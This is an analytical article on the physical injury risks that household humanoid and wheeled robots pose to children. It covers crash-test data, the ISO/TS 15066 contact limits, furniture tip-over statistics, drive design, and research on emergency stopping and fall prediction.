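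A blow can injure someone even when its head injury score is low. Under cautious assumptions, a heavy robot could break the weaker bones of the face at 0.5 to 1 m/s. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues found in *The "DLR Crash Report"* that the 235 kg and 2,350 kg robots could also compress an adult dummy's chest to a potentially lethal depth at about 4 m/s, even with nothing behind the dummy. The trunk is so heavy that the robot pushes the ribs in before the body moves out of the way. A chest impact lasted more than 150 milliseconds, compared with about 5 for a head impact.

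One volunteer also let the 14 kg arm hit him in the chest, abdomen and shoulder at up to 2.7 m/s, and in the head at up to 1.5 m/s, and was not injured. This supports the dummy results for light arms and healthy adults, but provides little evidence about toddlers.

### Crash tests with a child dummy

The most relevant tests for families come from Switzerland. *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* (Paez-Granados and Billard, 2022) reports 14 impacts by a wheeled mobility robot on a child dummy (15 kg, 1.05 m tall) and five on an adult male dummy (81.5 kg, 1.8 m tall). At a car crash-test centre, rails guided the robot into the dummies at 1.0, 1.5 and 3.1 m/s, and it struck them with a flat block of hard nylon. The robot weighed 60 kg empty and 133 kg with a dummy passenger.

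| Impact | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 3.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's head, 133 kg robot | HIC 10 | HIC 44 | HIC 549; 14% risk of serious injury |
| Child's chest, 60 kg robot | No significant risk | No significant risk | 32% risk of serious injury |
| Child's chest, 133 kg robot | No significant risk | No significant risk | 51% risk of serious injury |
| Adult's lower leg, 133 kg robot | 8% risk of fracture | 15% risk of fracture | 33% risk of fracture |

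Raising the robot's speed from 1.5 to 3.1 m/s multiplied the child's head injury criterion (HIC) by more than twelve. Raising its weight from 60 to 133 kg had much less effect. The peak force on the child's chest only rose from 1.26 to 1.27 kN, although the heavier robot pressed the chest in further. Height explains most of the difference between the child and the adult, because a bumper that hits an adult's shin can hit a child's chest or head.

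The percentages are less certain than they look. Data on injured children are scarce, so Paez-Granados and Billard estimated the figures for children by scaling adult data, and the result for each combination of speed and body part is based on one or two impacts. Their simulations also predicted that a robot moving at 0.15 m/s would give a young child a concussion, which is hard to believe because small children often bump their heads on tables at higher speeds.

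In half of the 14 child tests, the worst blow came after the initial impact, when the dummy fell over and its head hit the concrete hard enough to suggest a serious injury. This happened at both low and high speeds. The proportion is probably lower for real children at home, because a dummy can't step back or put out its hands, and most homes have softer floors than bare concrete. But real children often do fall. The boy whom a G1 kicked in Xinjiang ended up on the ground, according to a report in the AI Incident Database (2026).

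In the rod model, Sprout's head would reach a standing child's at 1.4 m/s, close to the 1.5 m/s at which the dummy's HIC was only 44 in these tests. The main danger to the child would then be her own fall. NEO's head would arrive at 4.5 m/s, over 40 per cent faster than in any of the tests. Extrapolating from the measured values, and allowing for NEO's lower effective mass, gives a HIC of very roughly 900 to 1,300, at least about twice the 5 per cent mark. This estimate is for a hard surface, and NEO's soft covering would reduce it.

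The Swiss robot hit the dummy horizontally, but NEO's head is moving more downwards than sideways when it hits the child's. Her neck and spine therefore keep her head from moving freely, so the standing child may be closer to the clamped case than in the simple calculation.

Even fewer tests clamp a child dummy. *Intelligent Collision Management in Dynamic Environments for Human-Centered Robots* (2017) mentions one in which a 200 kg mobile robot drove into a child dummy fixed to a wall at 2 and 6 km/h. The higher speed is about 1.7 m/s, a quarter of the speed at which NEO's head would hit the floor if it fell.

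### The contact limits in ISO/TS 15066

Factories that let people work beside robots without a fence have used much stricter limits. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, sets a maximum force for each region of the body. It has one value for clamping and another, usually twice as high, for a brief impact after which the person can move away:

| Body region | Clamping | Brief impact |
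|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | No value given |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | No value given |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N |

The specification gives no impact values for the head because designers are supposed to prevent such impacts altogether. It also sets pressure limits, which range from 110 to 300 N/cm² for clamping. DGUV (2019), the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that the pressure limits apply to fairly sharp robot surfaces and the force limits to blunt ones.

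Engineers turn a force limit into a speed limit with the same two-mass model that Haddadin and colleagues used. As *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes, they first work out how much energy the contact can absorb before it reaches the limit, and then how fast the robot may move without exceeding that energy. The specification models an adult's chest as a spring with a stiffness of 25 N/mm in front of a 40 kg trunk. At 280 N the spring holds

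E = F²/(2K) = 280² / (2 × 25,000) ≈ 1.6 J

An arm with an effective mass of 2 kg could therefore move at up to 1.3 m/s, which is fast enough for most chores. With NEO's 10 kg at the head, the limit would be 0.6 m/s. A humanoid of that size would exceed the permitted speed several times over if it fell on someone. The limits are useful for designing arm movements, but for falls a developer needs a standard based on injury.

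The gap is so large because the limits mark the point at which contact begins to hurt. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that the University of Mainz tested 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body to find the onset of pain. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* explains that the pressure limits come from this study and apply only when a fairly sharp part of the robot clamps someone. The force limits for blunt contact came from older literature and are listed as preliminary in the specification. Researchers have since tested over 100 more people with a pendulum and a pressing device to find better values, according to DGUV.

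None of this covers children, because the specification is for workplaces and researchers can't ethically press on a three-year-old until it hurts. Scaling the adult values down by weight isn't enough, because a child's ribs bend more easily than an adult's and may protect the organs behind them less well even when they don't break. The specification also assumes a 40 kg trunk, which is nearly three times as heavy as the whole Swiss child dummy. Its rule that robots must stay away from the head is hard to follow at home, where a toddler's head is at the height of a robot's hands.

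### Fall tests with humanoids

Researchers have recently begun to make real humanoids fall on purpose, but mainly to find out what happens to the robot. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes tests in which a life-size humanoid called PM01 fell after slipping, tripping or losing power, with and without a protective layer. Pressure-sensitive film on its body recorded the impacts. The layer reduced the area where pressure exceeded 10 MPa from 675 to 143 cm², and the robot still worked after every protected fall.

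That should reduce the owner's repair costs, but 10 MPa is a very high threshold for a person underneath. It equals 1,000 N/cm², more than three times the highest clamping limit in ISO/TS 15066, so a surface that stays below it could still injure someone badly. The film also measured contact with the ground, which doesn't deform as a child's body would. *SafeFall* (2025), which trains humanoids to fall more gently, likewise measures the forces on the robot.

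In a useful and fairly simple test, a developer could stand a child dummy next to the robot, cut the robot's power and measure what happens, then repeat the test with the dummy on the floor. Car-testing centres already have the dummies and sensors.

### What falling furniture does to children

Until someone runs that test, the best data on heavy objects falling on children at home come from accidents with furniture and televisions. A chest of drawers can weigh as much as a humanoid and be about as tall as a small one. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) counts the deaths it learns of and estimates injuries from a sample of about 100 hospitals.

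Suchy (2024), in *Product Instability or Tip-Over Injuries and Fatalities*, estimates that American emergency departments treated 17,800 people a year for tip-over injuries from 2020 to 2022. Of these, 7,800 were under 18. One-year-olds had the highest rate:

| Age | Injuries per 100,000 people per year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 46 |
| 2 | 32 |
| 3 | 27 |
| 4 | 19 |
| All under 18 | 11 |
| 18 to 59 | 3 |
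| 60 and over | 5 |

Between January 2013 and July 2023, the CPSC learned of 217 tip-over deaths. Children accounted for 155 of them, or about 15 a year, and people aged 60 or over for another 56. Only six of the dead were between 18 and 59, although adults of that age made some 94,000 emergency visits for tip-overs from 2013 to 2022. There was roughly one death for every 16,000 visits in that group, compared with about one in 800 for children and one in 700 for older people. Relative to emergency visits, deaths were thus around twenty times as common among children and older people as among other adults. A developer who tests a robot only around its own engineers will therefore underestimate the danger to children and older people.

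Most injuries were not severe. Bruises and scrapes made up 27 per cent, and fractures 15 per cent. Two-thirds of the deaths involved head injuries. Half of the victims were crushed and remained under the object, and another 18 per cent suffocated because of the position it left them in. For many of them, how quickly someone removed the object may have mattered as much as how hard it hit.

The rod model does not account for a robot that falls on someone, switches itself off and stays there as a dead weight. If NEO lies with its feet on the floor and its upper end on a child's chest, it presses down with about half its weight, or 147 N. That exceeds the specification's 140 N limit for clamping an adult's chest. Figure 03 would press with about 300 N. Even Sprout, the lightest of the six robots, weighs about twice as much as a typical toddler, who could not push it off.

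The estimated number of tip-over injuries fell from 33,800 in 2013 to 17,400 in 2022, and CPSC (2025) says that its campaign to get people to anchor their furniture contributed to the decline. But injuries involving televisions fell by 82 per cent, while those involving only furniture fell by 27 per cent. Suchy notes that wall-mounted flat screens had replaced heavy picture-tube sets. These screens are both lighter and fixed in place, so we can't tell from the figures which change helped more. The pandemic may also have affected the figures for the last few years. A household humanoid has to move around to do its work, so designers can make it lighter but can't fix it to a wall.

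The tip-over record can't be used to predict how many children robots will hurt. Nearly every home has several pieces of furniture that could fall, and nobody counts the times when one falls without hitting anyone. Furniture also tends to fall because someone climbs on it or pulls it, whereas a two-legged robot can fall without anyone touching it, in any room it walks through, including one where a child is playing. But unlike furniture, a robot can stay away from children, or sit down when one comes near, if its software recognises them reliably.

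## Limiting force through weight, softness and motor design

A robot's size limits how hard it can fall on someone, and no software fault can change that. If two robots have the same shape and materials, the taller one is also wider and deeper, so mass grows with the cube of height. The energy of a fall is mgL/2, where m is mass, g is gravitational acceleration and L is height, so it grows with the fourth power of height. A robot twice as tall weighs 8 times as much and falls with 16 times the energy.

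Robots differ in build as well as height. If Fauna enlarged Sprout to NEO's height and kept its proportions, Sprout would weigh 88 kg and fall with about 720 J of energy. NEO weighs 30 kg and falls with 247 J, because 1X built a much lighter body for its height.

### Brooks's warning and the makers' replies

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), roboticist Rodney Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from any full-size walking robot. His former company, Rethink Robotics, sold thousands of robots to factories around the world.

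Brooks starts with how humanoid robots balance. People's legs are springy, and their tendons store energy and reuse it at the next step. Current humanoids are stiff, and they correct a wobble by driving powerful motors hard. If the correction works, the legs get rid of the extra energy by pushing against the ground over the next few hundred milliseconds. If it fails, the metal legs swing through the air at high speed and hit anyone in their way. Brooks told a reader that cutting the power at that point doesn't help much because the limbs are already moving.

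Many people have felt safe standing next to a half-size humanoid, but Brooks calculates that a robot twice as big needs 2³ = 8 times as much energy. This is probably too low. Eight times the mass needs eight times the force for the same acceleration, and the bigger leg also moves twice as far. Energy is force times distance, so the factor is 16. Brooks also expects more than 8, but for a different reason. A leg's strength grows only with its cross-section, so a bigger robot needs disproportionately thick legs.

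Brooks relies on physics and experience here, and gives no injury data. He was much too close to a Digit, Agility Robotics' humanoid, when it fell a few years ago, and he hasn't dared go near a walking one since. He also has a commercial interest, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots. Three metres is a reasonable margin for a 1.7 m robot that may stumble a step or two before it falls, but hardly any kitchen is big enough to allow that margin. He may also be too relaxed about smaller robots, since the G1 that kicked a boy in Xinjiang is only 132 cm tall.

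Fauna Robotics chose to build a small robot. *Fauna Sprout* (Fauna Robotics team, 2026) cites Brooks's essay to support this choice and concedes that the robot's height is a limitation in some places. Brooks would probably object that a short robot gives up the main selling point of humanoids, which is that they can do any human job in rooms built for adults. He thinks the business case requires a robot large enough to be dangerous.

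1X kept NEO at adult height but cut its weight. The cube law applies to robots of the same build, so it overstates the danger from NEO, but the point about flailing legs still applies. Fortune (2026) describes NEO as soft and slow-moving, and adds that "sometimes it falls over". 1X says NEO can carry 25 kg. If it falls while holding that load 1 m above the floor, the load adds 245 J, doubling the energy of the fall.

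### Why gears make an arm feel heavier

When a robot arm hits someone, the force they feel depends on the arm's weight and also on its spinning motors, which resist being stopped.

Small electric motors turn fast but weakly, so engineers put a gearbox between the motor and the joint. A gearbox with ratio N makes the joint turn N times more slowly than the motor, with N times the torque. If the joint turns at speed ω, the motor's rotor turns at Nω. With rotor inertia J, its kinetic energy is

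½ × J × (Nω)² = ½ × (N²J) × ω²

To anyone pushing on the arm, the rotor therefore behaves as if its inertia were N²J. Engineers call this the reflected inertia. At a hand that is a distance r from the joint, it feels like an extra mass of

m = N²J / r²

A rotor with J = 0.0001 kg m² could be a solid cylinder 6 cm across weighing about 220 g. At the shoulder of a 0.5 m arm, with a gear ratio of 100, it adds 0.0001 × 100² / 0.5² = 4 kg of effective mass at the hand. With a ratio of 10, it adds 0.04 kg.

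This hundredfold difference assumes the same motor, which delivers only a tenth of the torque at a ratio of 10, so the designer needs a bigger motor to get the torque back. *Reacting to Contact* (Bhatia, Mason and Johnson, 2022) lists several models of how a motor's torque and inertia grow with its size. In one, making the radius ten times as large while keeping the mass constant gives ten times the torque but a hundred times the inertia, which cancels the whole advantage of the lower ratio.

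Morgan, Xie and colleagues (2026) explain in *AthenaZero* that low gear ratios help because gears add mass, inertia and friction. They built AthenaZero, a two-armed research robot with low-ratio motors, and calculated how heavy its wrists and those of several commercial arms would feel in a collision. The rotors more than doubled this effective mass in the arms with ratios of 80 or more, but made little difference in AthenaZero. The rest of AthenaZero's reduction in effective mass came from its lighter arms. The Franka FR3, a common research robot, has 11.1 kg beyond the shoulder, compared with 6.0 kg for AthenaZero and 4.5 kg for a human arm.

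AthenaZero's effective mass is about a tenth of a conventional arm's and similar to a person's, which Morgan and colleagues put at 2.76 kg. In the two-mass model from the crash tests, reducing effective mass from 27.6 to 2.76 kg at the same speed lowers the peak force by about a third on an adult head that is free to move, and by about two-thirds on one against a wall. Reducing the arm's effective mass does very little to limit the force of a fall, because the weight of the whole body comes down.

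### Can software make a heavy arm feel light?

A controller can make an arm yield more easily, up to a point, by measuring the torque at a joint and driving the motor in response. Earlier research cited by Morgan and colleagues found that this typically reduces the apparent motor inertia by a factor of about 4 to 6 before stability becomes a problem. But the controller can only respond to a force it has already measured, so the arm still first hits with its real inertia.

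Bhatia and colleagues worked this out for a robot finger that hits a fixed object. They added up the impulse, meaning force multiplied by time, over three phases:

I = m_f v + F_s² / (2kv) + √(8F_s³ / (9ak_m))

The first term is the impact, where m_f is the mass of the finger and v is its speed. The second term covers the time until the force reaches the detection threshold F_s, where k is the combined stiffness of the finger and its controller. The third covers the time the robot needs to back away with acceleration a, when only the mechanical stiffness k_m remains. A better sensor or a faster motor shrinks the last two terms, but only a lighter or slower finger shrinks the first.

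They also drove the fingers of a direct-drive hand and a commercial gripper into a force sensor. For easily backdrivable systems, a faster approach sometimes gave a lower total impulse, since a slow finger takes longer to build up the force that triggers detection. But a long, gentle push can have the same impulse as a short blow that breaks a bone, so this result doesn't show that faster is safer.

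### What each kind of drive costs

Developers choose among four main ways of driving a joint, and some robots combine them:

| Drive | How it works | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ratio gears | A small, fast motor drives the joint through a ratio of 80 or more | Precise; holds a load with little power | High reflected inertia and friction |
| Series elastic | A spring sits between the gearbox and the joint | Absorbs shocks; the stretch of the spring shows the force | Slower, less precise control of force |
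| Low-ratio gears | A large motor drives the joint through a ratio of around 10 | Backdrivable; motor current shows the force | Less holding strength and stiffness |
| Tendons | Cables connect the joint to a motor nearer the body | Light arms and hands | Complex routing, wear |

Most "collaborative" factory arms use high gear ratios. Morgan and colleagues point out that these arms rely on programmed safeguards for safety and have to move far below their top speed near people. *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025) notes that a higher ratio adds static torque but also adds inertia and friction and usually makes force control slower.

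The spring in a series elastic joint keeps the motor's inertia from adding to an impact, at least for the first instant. It also limits how fast the robot can change the force it applies, and a very soft spring makes the arm floppy. A spring near the hand softens a blow from the hand but doesn't protect someone hit by the upper arm. By contrast, an arm with low-ratio gearing moves easily when pushed anywhere along its length.

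Motors with low gear ratios have trouble holding a load for long. The gearbox multiplies their torque less, so they need more current to hold the same load, and the current heats them. Morgan and colleagues designed AthenaZero to hold loads for minutes instead of indefinitely. Sprout, whose motors are also backdrivable, has similar limits. According to its specifications, one outstretched arm can in theory hold 3.7 kg for up to 10 seconds, 1.75 kg for up to 90 seconds, and only 0.7 kg indefinitely.

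Tendons wear out with use, and 1X rates NEO's tendon drive for 2 million load cycles at the normal load, or 100,000 at three times that load. It also advertises a one-day replacement service. At one normal load every 10 seconds, a tendon would reach 2 million cycles after about 5,600 working hours. At one triple load a minute, it would reach 100,000 cycles after about 1,700 hours, or under two years at 1,000 hours a year. If a tendon snaps while NEO is holding something heavy, the robot could drop it, so the replacement schedule affects safety as well as repair costs.

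### Sprout's body

Fauna combines a small body with several measures against minor injuries. Soft panels cover the outside, and the joints leave few gaps that could pinch a finger. The designers also minimized hot surfaces and electrical hazards. They chose a motor and gear ratio for each joint separately, because an oversized motor adds weight and needs more power. Conservative torque limits restrict how hard the joints can push.

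Sprout's walking and posture policies are also trained to yield when someone bumps into the robot. In simulation, Fauna pushed the robot unexpectedly and rewarded the policies for keeping it stable while resisting the push as little as possible.

Its grippers open and close with a single joint each, and software limits the force at the fingertips to 12 N. That is less than a tenth of the 140 N that ISO/TS 15066 allows for clamping an adult's hand. But the limit is only as good as the software that enforces it, and the Fauna team doesn't publish how hard the gripper could close without it. The team's paper contains no impact or contact-force tests either. (Sprout does have a separate safety processor, which should catch some software faults.)

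### NEO's body

NEO's designers put most of their effort into the motors. According to the investment researchers at Contrary Research, 1X, which began as Halodi Robotics, rejected high-ratio gears early on and instead developed a cable drive with low-friction motors. In the current hands, motors in the forearm pull tendons that run through the wrist. 1X's *NEO's Hands* (2026) gives the hands' gear ratios as roughly 5 to 15, compared with the 100 to 200 common in other robot hands. With the same rotor, lowering the ratio from 100 to 10 would cut the reflected inertia a hundredfold, though as with arms, the real gain is smaller.

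A knitted nylon suit goes over NEO's polymer lattice. 1X attributes the low weight to having fewer components.

The company calls the hands "gentle by construction" and, as evidence, has released slow-motion videos of the fingers giving way when somebody slaps them, hits them with a hammer or shuts them in a drawer. The videos are good evidence that the hand survives rough treatment and that its joints yield, but they don't measure what happens to a child's finger when the motors close the hand on it.

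1X also lists a head injury criterion (HIC) below 250 for NEO. That would be reassuringly low, since a HIC of about 500 corresponds to a 5 per cent chance of serious injury for a small child. But the company doesn't say which part of NEO hit what, or how fast. The figure seems too low for a full fall onto a standing child, for which the rod model gave very roughly 900 to 1,300 on a hard surface. It may refer to a blow from an arm, or the padding may be extremely good, but outsiders can't tell without the test method.

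### Are these robots safe by construction?

Some of their safety does come from construction, in the sense that it survives a software crash. Other parts depend on a program doing its job:

| Feature | Works without software? | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low weight (both) | Yes | Anyone who buys one can weigh it |
| Soft panels (Sprout), lattice and suit (NEO) | Yes | No published impact tests |
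| Few or no pinch points (both) | Yes | Makers' word, but easy to check by hand |
| Low-inertia drive (NEO) | Yes | 1X's figures; calculations for other robots support the principle |
| Yielding when pushed (both) | Partly | Makers' descriptions and videos |
| 12 N grip limit (Sprout) | No | Fauna's word |
| HIC below 250 (NEO) | Unclear | 1X's word, without a test method |

Light, backdrivable arms protect people least against squeezing. Low inertia softens a blow because the arm carries less momentum, but it doesn't limit the force of a steady push, which comes from motor torque. A backdrivable joint gives way easily when its motor is idle, but it will keep pushing if a bad policy keeps commanding torque.

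1X advertises that the 30 kg NEO can lift 70 kg. Lifting that much takes almost 690 N, nearly five times the 140 N limit for clamping an adult's chest. The legs and back probably do much of this work, so the arms may not be able to squeeze that hard. But 1X also rates each arm for 8.2 kg, or 80 N, which is above the 65 N limit for an adult's face. An arm can usually push harder when it is bent. Sprout's short-term rating, for example, rises from 3.7 kg with the arm stretched forward to 11.2 kg with the elbow bent. If 1X measured its 8.2 kg with the arm stretched out, and NEO gains proportionally as much from bending it, the force would be about 240 N. Each finger can exert up to 45 N, so four of them could press something into the palm with as much as 180 N.

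Low inertia can make a robot more dangerous, because a light arm is easier to accelerate. AthenaZero throws baseballs at over 30 m/s, and a baseball at that speed carries about 65 J, enough to crack a skull in some of the cadaver tests. NEO's listed top hand speed is 8 m/s. Even if its hand had an effective mass of only 1 kg, it would carry 32 J at that speed, twenty times the 1.6 J that the workplace limits allow for a brief impact on an adult's chest. NEO normally moves slowly, presumably because its software limits its speed.

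Padding helps most with small bumps. It spreads the force over a larger area and stretches the impact over a longer distance, but the robot still brings the same energy into the collision. The average force is that energy divided by the stopping distance, so a layer that compresses by 2 cm stops a 1.6 J tap with an average of 80 N. NEO could fall on a standing child with 100 J. Stopping that in the same 2 cm would take an average of 5,000 N, and most padding would go flat long before the force got that high. Foam turns some of the energy into heat, but only until it is fully compressed. In a steady squeeze, padding lowers the pressure at sharp edges but doesn't change the total force.

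A limit that needs no software would protect better against squeezing, such as a motor too weak to exceed the safe force or a clutch that slips at a set torque. Both also limit what the robot can lift. A software limit is more convenient because it can change with the task, e.g. 12 N near a child and 60 N for a jar lid, but the robot has to know which situation it is in. Vargas (2026) similarly argues in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO's hands are impressive hardware but still need reliable autonomy before they can handle everyday chores.

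### What a weak robot can't do

Many household objects are light, but some of the most tedious chores involve heavy ones. The weights below are typical values, and the last two columns use the makers' own ratings:

| Object | Weight | Sprout, one arm stretched forward | NEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner plate | 0.6 kg | Indefinitely | One arm |
| Full one-litre bottle | 1.1 kg | Up to 90 seconds | One arm |
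| Full kettle | 2.7 kg | Up to 10 seconds | One arm |
| Bag of shopping | 6 kg | No | One arm |
| Basket of wet laundry | 10 kg | No | Both arms |

Sprout's grip often limits what it can carry more than its arm does. If two fingertips each press with 12 N and the friction coefficient is 0.5, they can hold up 2 × 0.5 × 12 = 12 N, or about 1.2 kg. On wet glass, where the coefficient might be 0.2, they can hold about 0.5 kg. Anything heavier needs a handle that the gripper can hook under. Sprout can therefore fetch a phone or put away toys, but it couldn't safely carry a casserole dish. Fauna accepts this because it designed the robot mainly for fetching, handing things over and physical interaction with people, and it wanted grippers that survive a fall.

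NEO has the strength for most of these jobs, but 1X has kept some of them off limits. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said that NEO can't pick up things that are very heavy, hot or sharp, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. That rules out most cooking and makes it awkward to load a dishwasher with knives. In July 2026, however, 1X listed pouring tea from a kettle among the things NEO's new hands can do. If the tea was hot, the company has relaxed its rule on hot things. Such a rule protects people from dangerous objects as well as from the robot, but it works only if the robot recognises those objects.

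The conflict between strength and safety is greatest for the people who might need a robot most. Brooks expects older people to want humanoids that help them stand up, wash and get out of bed. Supporting a quarter of a 70 kg person's weight requires about 170 N, more than the limit for clamping an adult's chest. A robot too weak to hurt anyone couldn't do this job, so one that can would have to be made safe through where and how it applies force.

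Low weight is also a drawback. Suppose NEO stands still on feet 20 cm long, with its weight over the middle of them. Someone leaning on it at a height of 1.2 m would start to tip it with a push of only about 25 N, less than the weight of a full kettle. To hold the person up, NEO would have to brace itself or take a step in time, or both would fall.

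## Staying upright, stopping and falling

A stop button that cuts the power halts a wheeled robot such as Memo but makes a two-legged one fall. Machinery standards treat the unpowered state as safe, and *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch the "fail-passive gap".

In a standard Siemens emergency stop, two switches cut the power. Ding and colleagues, who work at Siemens, put the chance that these switches fail dangerously at about 1.45 in a billion per hour. On a humanoid, the balancing software has to do the job of those switches. Nobody has established a failure rate for that software, and the standard for balancing robots is still a draft.

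### How fast an unpowered robot falls

Suppose a robot of NEO's height, 1.68 m, loses power while it leans 3 degrees, and brakes lock its joints. It topples like a rod, with an angular acceleration of

θ″ = (3g / 2L) × sin θ

where θ is the lean and L is the height. While the lean is small, it grows as

θ(t) ≈ θ₀ × cosh(λt), with λ = √(3g / 2L) ≈ 3.0 per second

The robot takes 0.6 seconds to reach a 10-degree lean, which hardly looks like a fall yet. After about 1.2 seconds it is leaning 45 degrees and its head is moving at 3.8 m/s. It hits the floor a quarter of a second later. If it was walking at 1 m/s when its feet stopped, it reaches 45 degrees in about half a second. A parent who presses the stop button because the robot is about to bump into a child could therefore cause a much worse impact, and would have a second or less to pull the child away.

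If the joints go limp instead of locking, the legs fold and the robot drops more steeply. It then falls across less of the floor, but anyone right next to it is still in danger.

### What a wheeled base solves

Stretch 4 carries 13 kg of ballast, and its base is 45 cm across. If its wheels touch the floor at the edge of the base and its weight is over the middle, the push needed at height h to start tipping it is

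F = mgb / (2h)

where b is the width of the base. At a height of 1.2 m this comes to about 85 N, compared with 25 N for a NEO that stands still and doesn't react. An adult who stumbles against Stretch could push harder than that, and so might a child who climbs on it. The weight that keeps a wheeled robot upright also makes it worse to be underneath. Stopping isn't entirely harmless on wheels either, because a tall robot can pitch forward if its brakes lock at speed.

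Wheels also limit where the robot can go. To pull a wheel of radius r over a threshold of height h, the robot needs a horizontal force of

F = W × √(2rh − h²) / (r − h)

where W is the weight on that wheel. With a radius of 7.5 cm, a 1 cm threshold takes 58 per cent of W and a 2 cm threshold takes 93 per cent. As h approaches r the force grows without limit, so ordinary wheels can't climb stairs at all. A family with two floors has to carry the robot up or buy a second one.

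A wheeled robot can easily fall down stairs, so it depends on sensors to keep it away from the edge. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) reports tests of service robots in which the emergency stop worked immediately and a laser scanner detected the edge of a staircase in time. In another test, a camera failed to detect the leg of a charcoal grill.

### Stopping on two legs

A humanoid can also stop with its power on and keep balancing. Ding and colleagues tested this with a Unitree G1 that was moving a small cube between two workstations. They broke its wireless safety link in four ways, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a stable stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. Stopping takes longer if one foot is in the air, because the robot has to put it down first, and braking too hard can itself cause a fall. Safety engineers assume that a person walks at 1.6 m/s,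 so somebody could cover 2 m before the robot stands still, and people in a kitchen are usually closer than that.

The stopping movement can also hit something. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) simulated a G1 picking up an object, carrying it and putting it down. They interrupted the task at many moments and made the robot return to a standard standing pose. At about 28 per cent of those moments, stopping led to a collision or a fall. Usually the legs stayed still and the upper body hit something as it moved into the pose. In a home, it could hit a child standing beside the robot.

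Sun and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict whether a stop would work. On five new runs by a real G1, it correctly identified 94 per cent of the moments when stopping would fail, but only 70 per cent of those when stopping would succeed. In simulation, its predictions were also less accurate on high-friction floors, where the robot's feet gripped and it tipped over their edges as it braked. Some carpets and rubber mats may have the same effect.

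When stopping upright looks unlikely to work, a robot can go down on purpose. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained a G1 humanoid to choose between stopping upright and going down. One network estimates the chance that a stop will succeed, and another estimates how close the robot is to falling. The robot tries to stop only if both estimates have been good for the last five readings, which span a tenth of a second. Otherwise it switches to damping, in which the motors only resist movement and the robot sinks to the floor.

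The stopping part works well at moderate speeds. It succeeded in 96.4 per cent of 179,650 simulated stops from poses it had not trained on, and its limit was around 2 to 3 m/s. On a real G1, it failed in 6 of 120 attempts across four motions, but in 28 of 30 on the hardest one. (Long and colleagues did not record the robot's posture in these trials, so they inferred the falls from the two networks' output.)

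The choice between stopping and going down has a drawback that matters more in a home than in a laboratory. These are the results for one set of 16,161 simulated stops:

| Outcome | Robot always tries to stop | Robot chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Stays standing | 15,364 | 13,873 |
| Tries to stop and falls | 797 | 31 |
| Goes down on purpose | 0 | 2,257 |

Letting the robot choose between stopping and going down on purpose almost eliminates failed stops, but it ends up on the floor nearly three times as often. That might be worthwhile if going down on purpose were very gentle, but with simple damping it isn't. In the simulations for *SafeFall*, a robot that switched to damping hit the ground with a peak force only 22 per cent lower than one that kept trying to walk. Looser settings for the two networks would cause fewer unnecessary descents but more failed stops. Long and colleagues describe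 their damping mode as a placeholder for a better way of falling.

### Sitting down and backup power

All of these powered stops leave the robot standing, so a later fault can still make it fall. It would be safer to stop, sit or kneel, and only then switch off. A robot sitting on the floor is about half as tall as a standing one, so in the rod model NEO would topple with roughly 124 J instead of 247 J. If its back and arms rest on something, it may not topple at all.

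Sitting down takes time, and the robot has to check that no child or dog is behind it. Its knees and hips also close as it sits, which can trap fingers. So it makes sense for the robot to stop upright first and sit down once the area is clear, unless the fault will soon make it lose its balance anyway.

If the main battery fails, the robot needs another source of power to do any of this. It wouldn't need much energy. If the motors draw 500 W for three seconds, they use 1,500 J. A phone battery holds more than 50,000 J, although it couldn't deliver energy that fast. Failures outside the power supply, such as a broken knee motor or a crashed computer, are a harder problem because a backup battery doesn't help with them.

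As a simpler last resort, engineers can wire the leg motors so that the legs sink slowly without a battery or software. An electric motor with its terminals connected together resists being turned, because the turning generates a current that opposes the motion. A gearbox with ratio N multiplies both this resistance and the motor's inertia by N². With the same motor, the low gear ratios that make an arm gentle would therefore make an unpowered leg fold faster.

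### SafeFall: learning to fall

Some falls are unavoidable. In November 2025, a group of Chinese researchers published SafeFall, a system for making them less destructive. It runs alongside a robot's normal walking software and takes over only when it predicts a fall.

They first made a simulated G1 fall in many ways. They shoved it, made its feet slip, put obstacles up to 15 cm high in its path, delayed its signals by up to 200 milliseconds, added sensor noise and changed its physical properties. Each of the 81,920 simulated runs combined one to three of these disturbances.

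From these runs, a small neural network learned to predict falls. It receives the tilt and rotation of the pelvis and the position and speed of every joint. The difficulty was to decide when a stumble becomes a fall, since there is no clear boundary. The researchers labelled the first two-thirds of each run before impact as safe and the last moments as falling, and left out everything in between. The length of those last moments sets a trade-off between early warnings and false alarms:

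| Period labelled as falling | Stable moments mistaken for a fall | Average warning before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Last 0.1 seconds | 0.04% | 0.29 seconds |
| Last 0.2 seconds | 0.06% | 0.41 seconds |
| Last 0.4 seconds | 0.16% | 0.70 seconds |

(The paper's text credits the 0.41-second warning to the 0.1-second label, which contradicts its own table.)

The predictor checks the robot 50 times a second, or 180,000 times an hour, so a false alarm rate of 0.06 per cent would mean about 108 false alarms an hour. Each one could make a healthy robot drop to the floor. The real number should be far lower, because errors cluster and the simulated robots were under constant disturbance. In push tests on a real G1, the predictor raised no false alarms. But if a home robot may fall needlessly only once in 1,000 hours, the predictor can raise only one false alarm in 180 million checks. *Standing Tall*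 (Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai, 2025) also reports no false alarms on a real two-legged robot, but the robot was standing during the tests.

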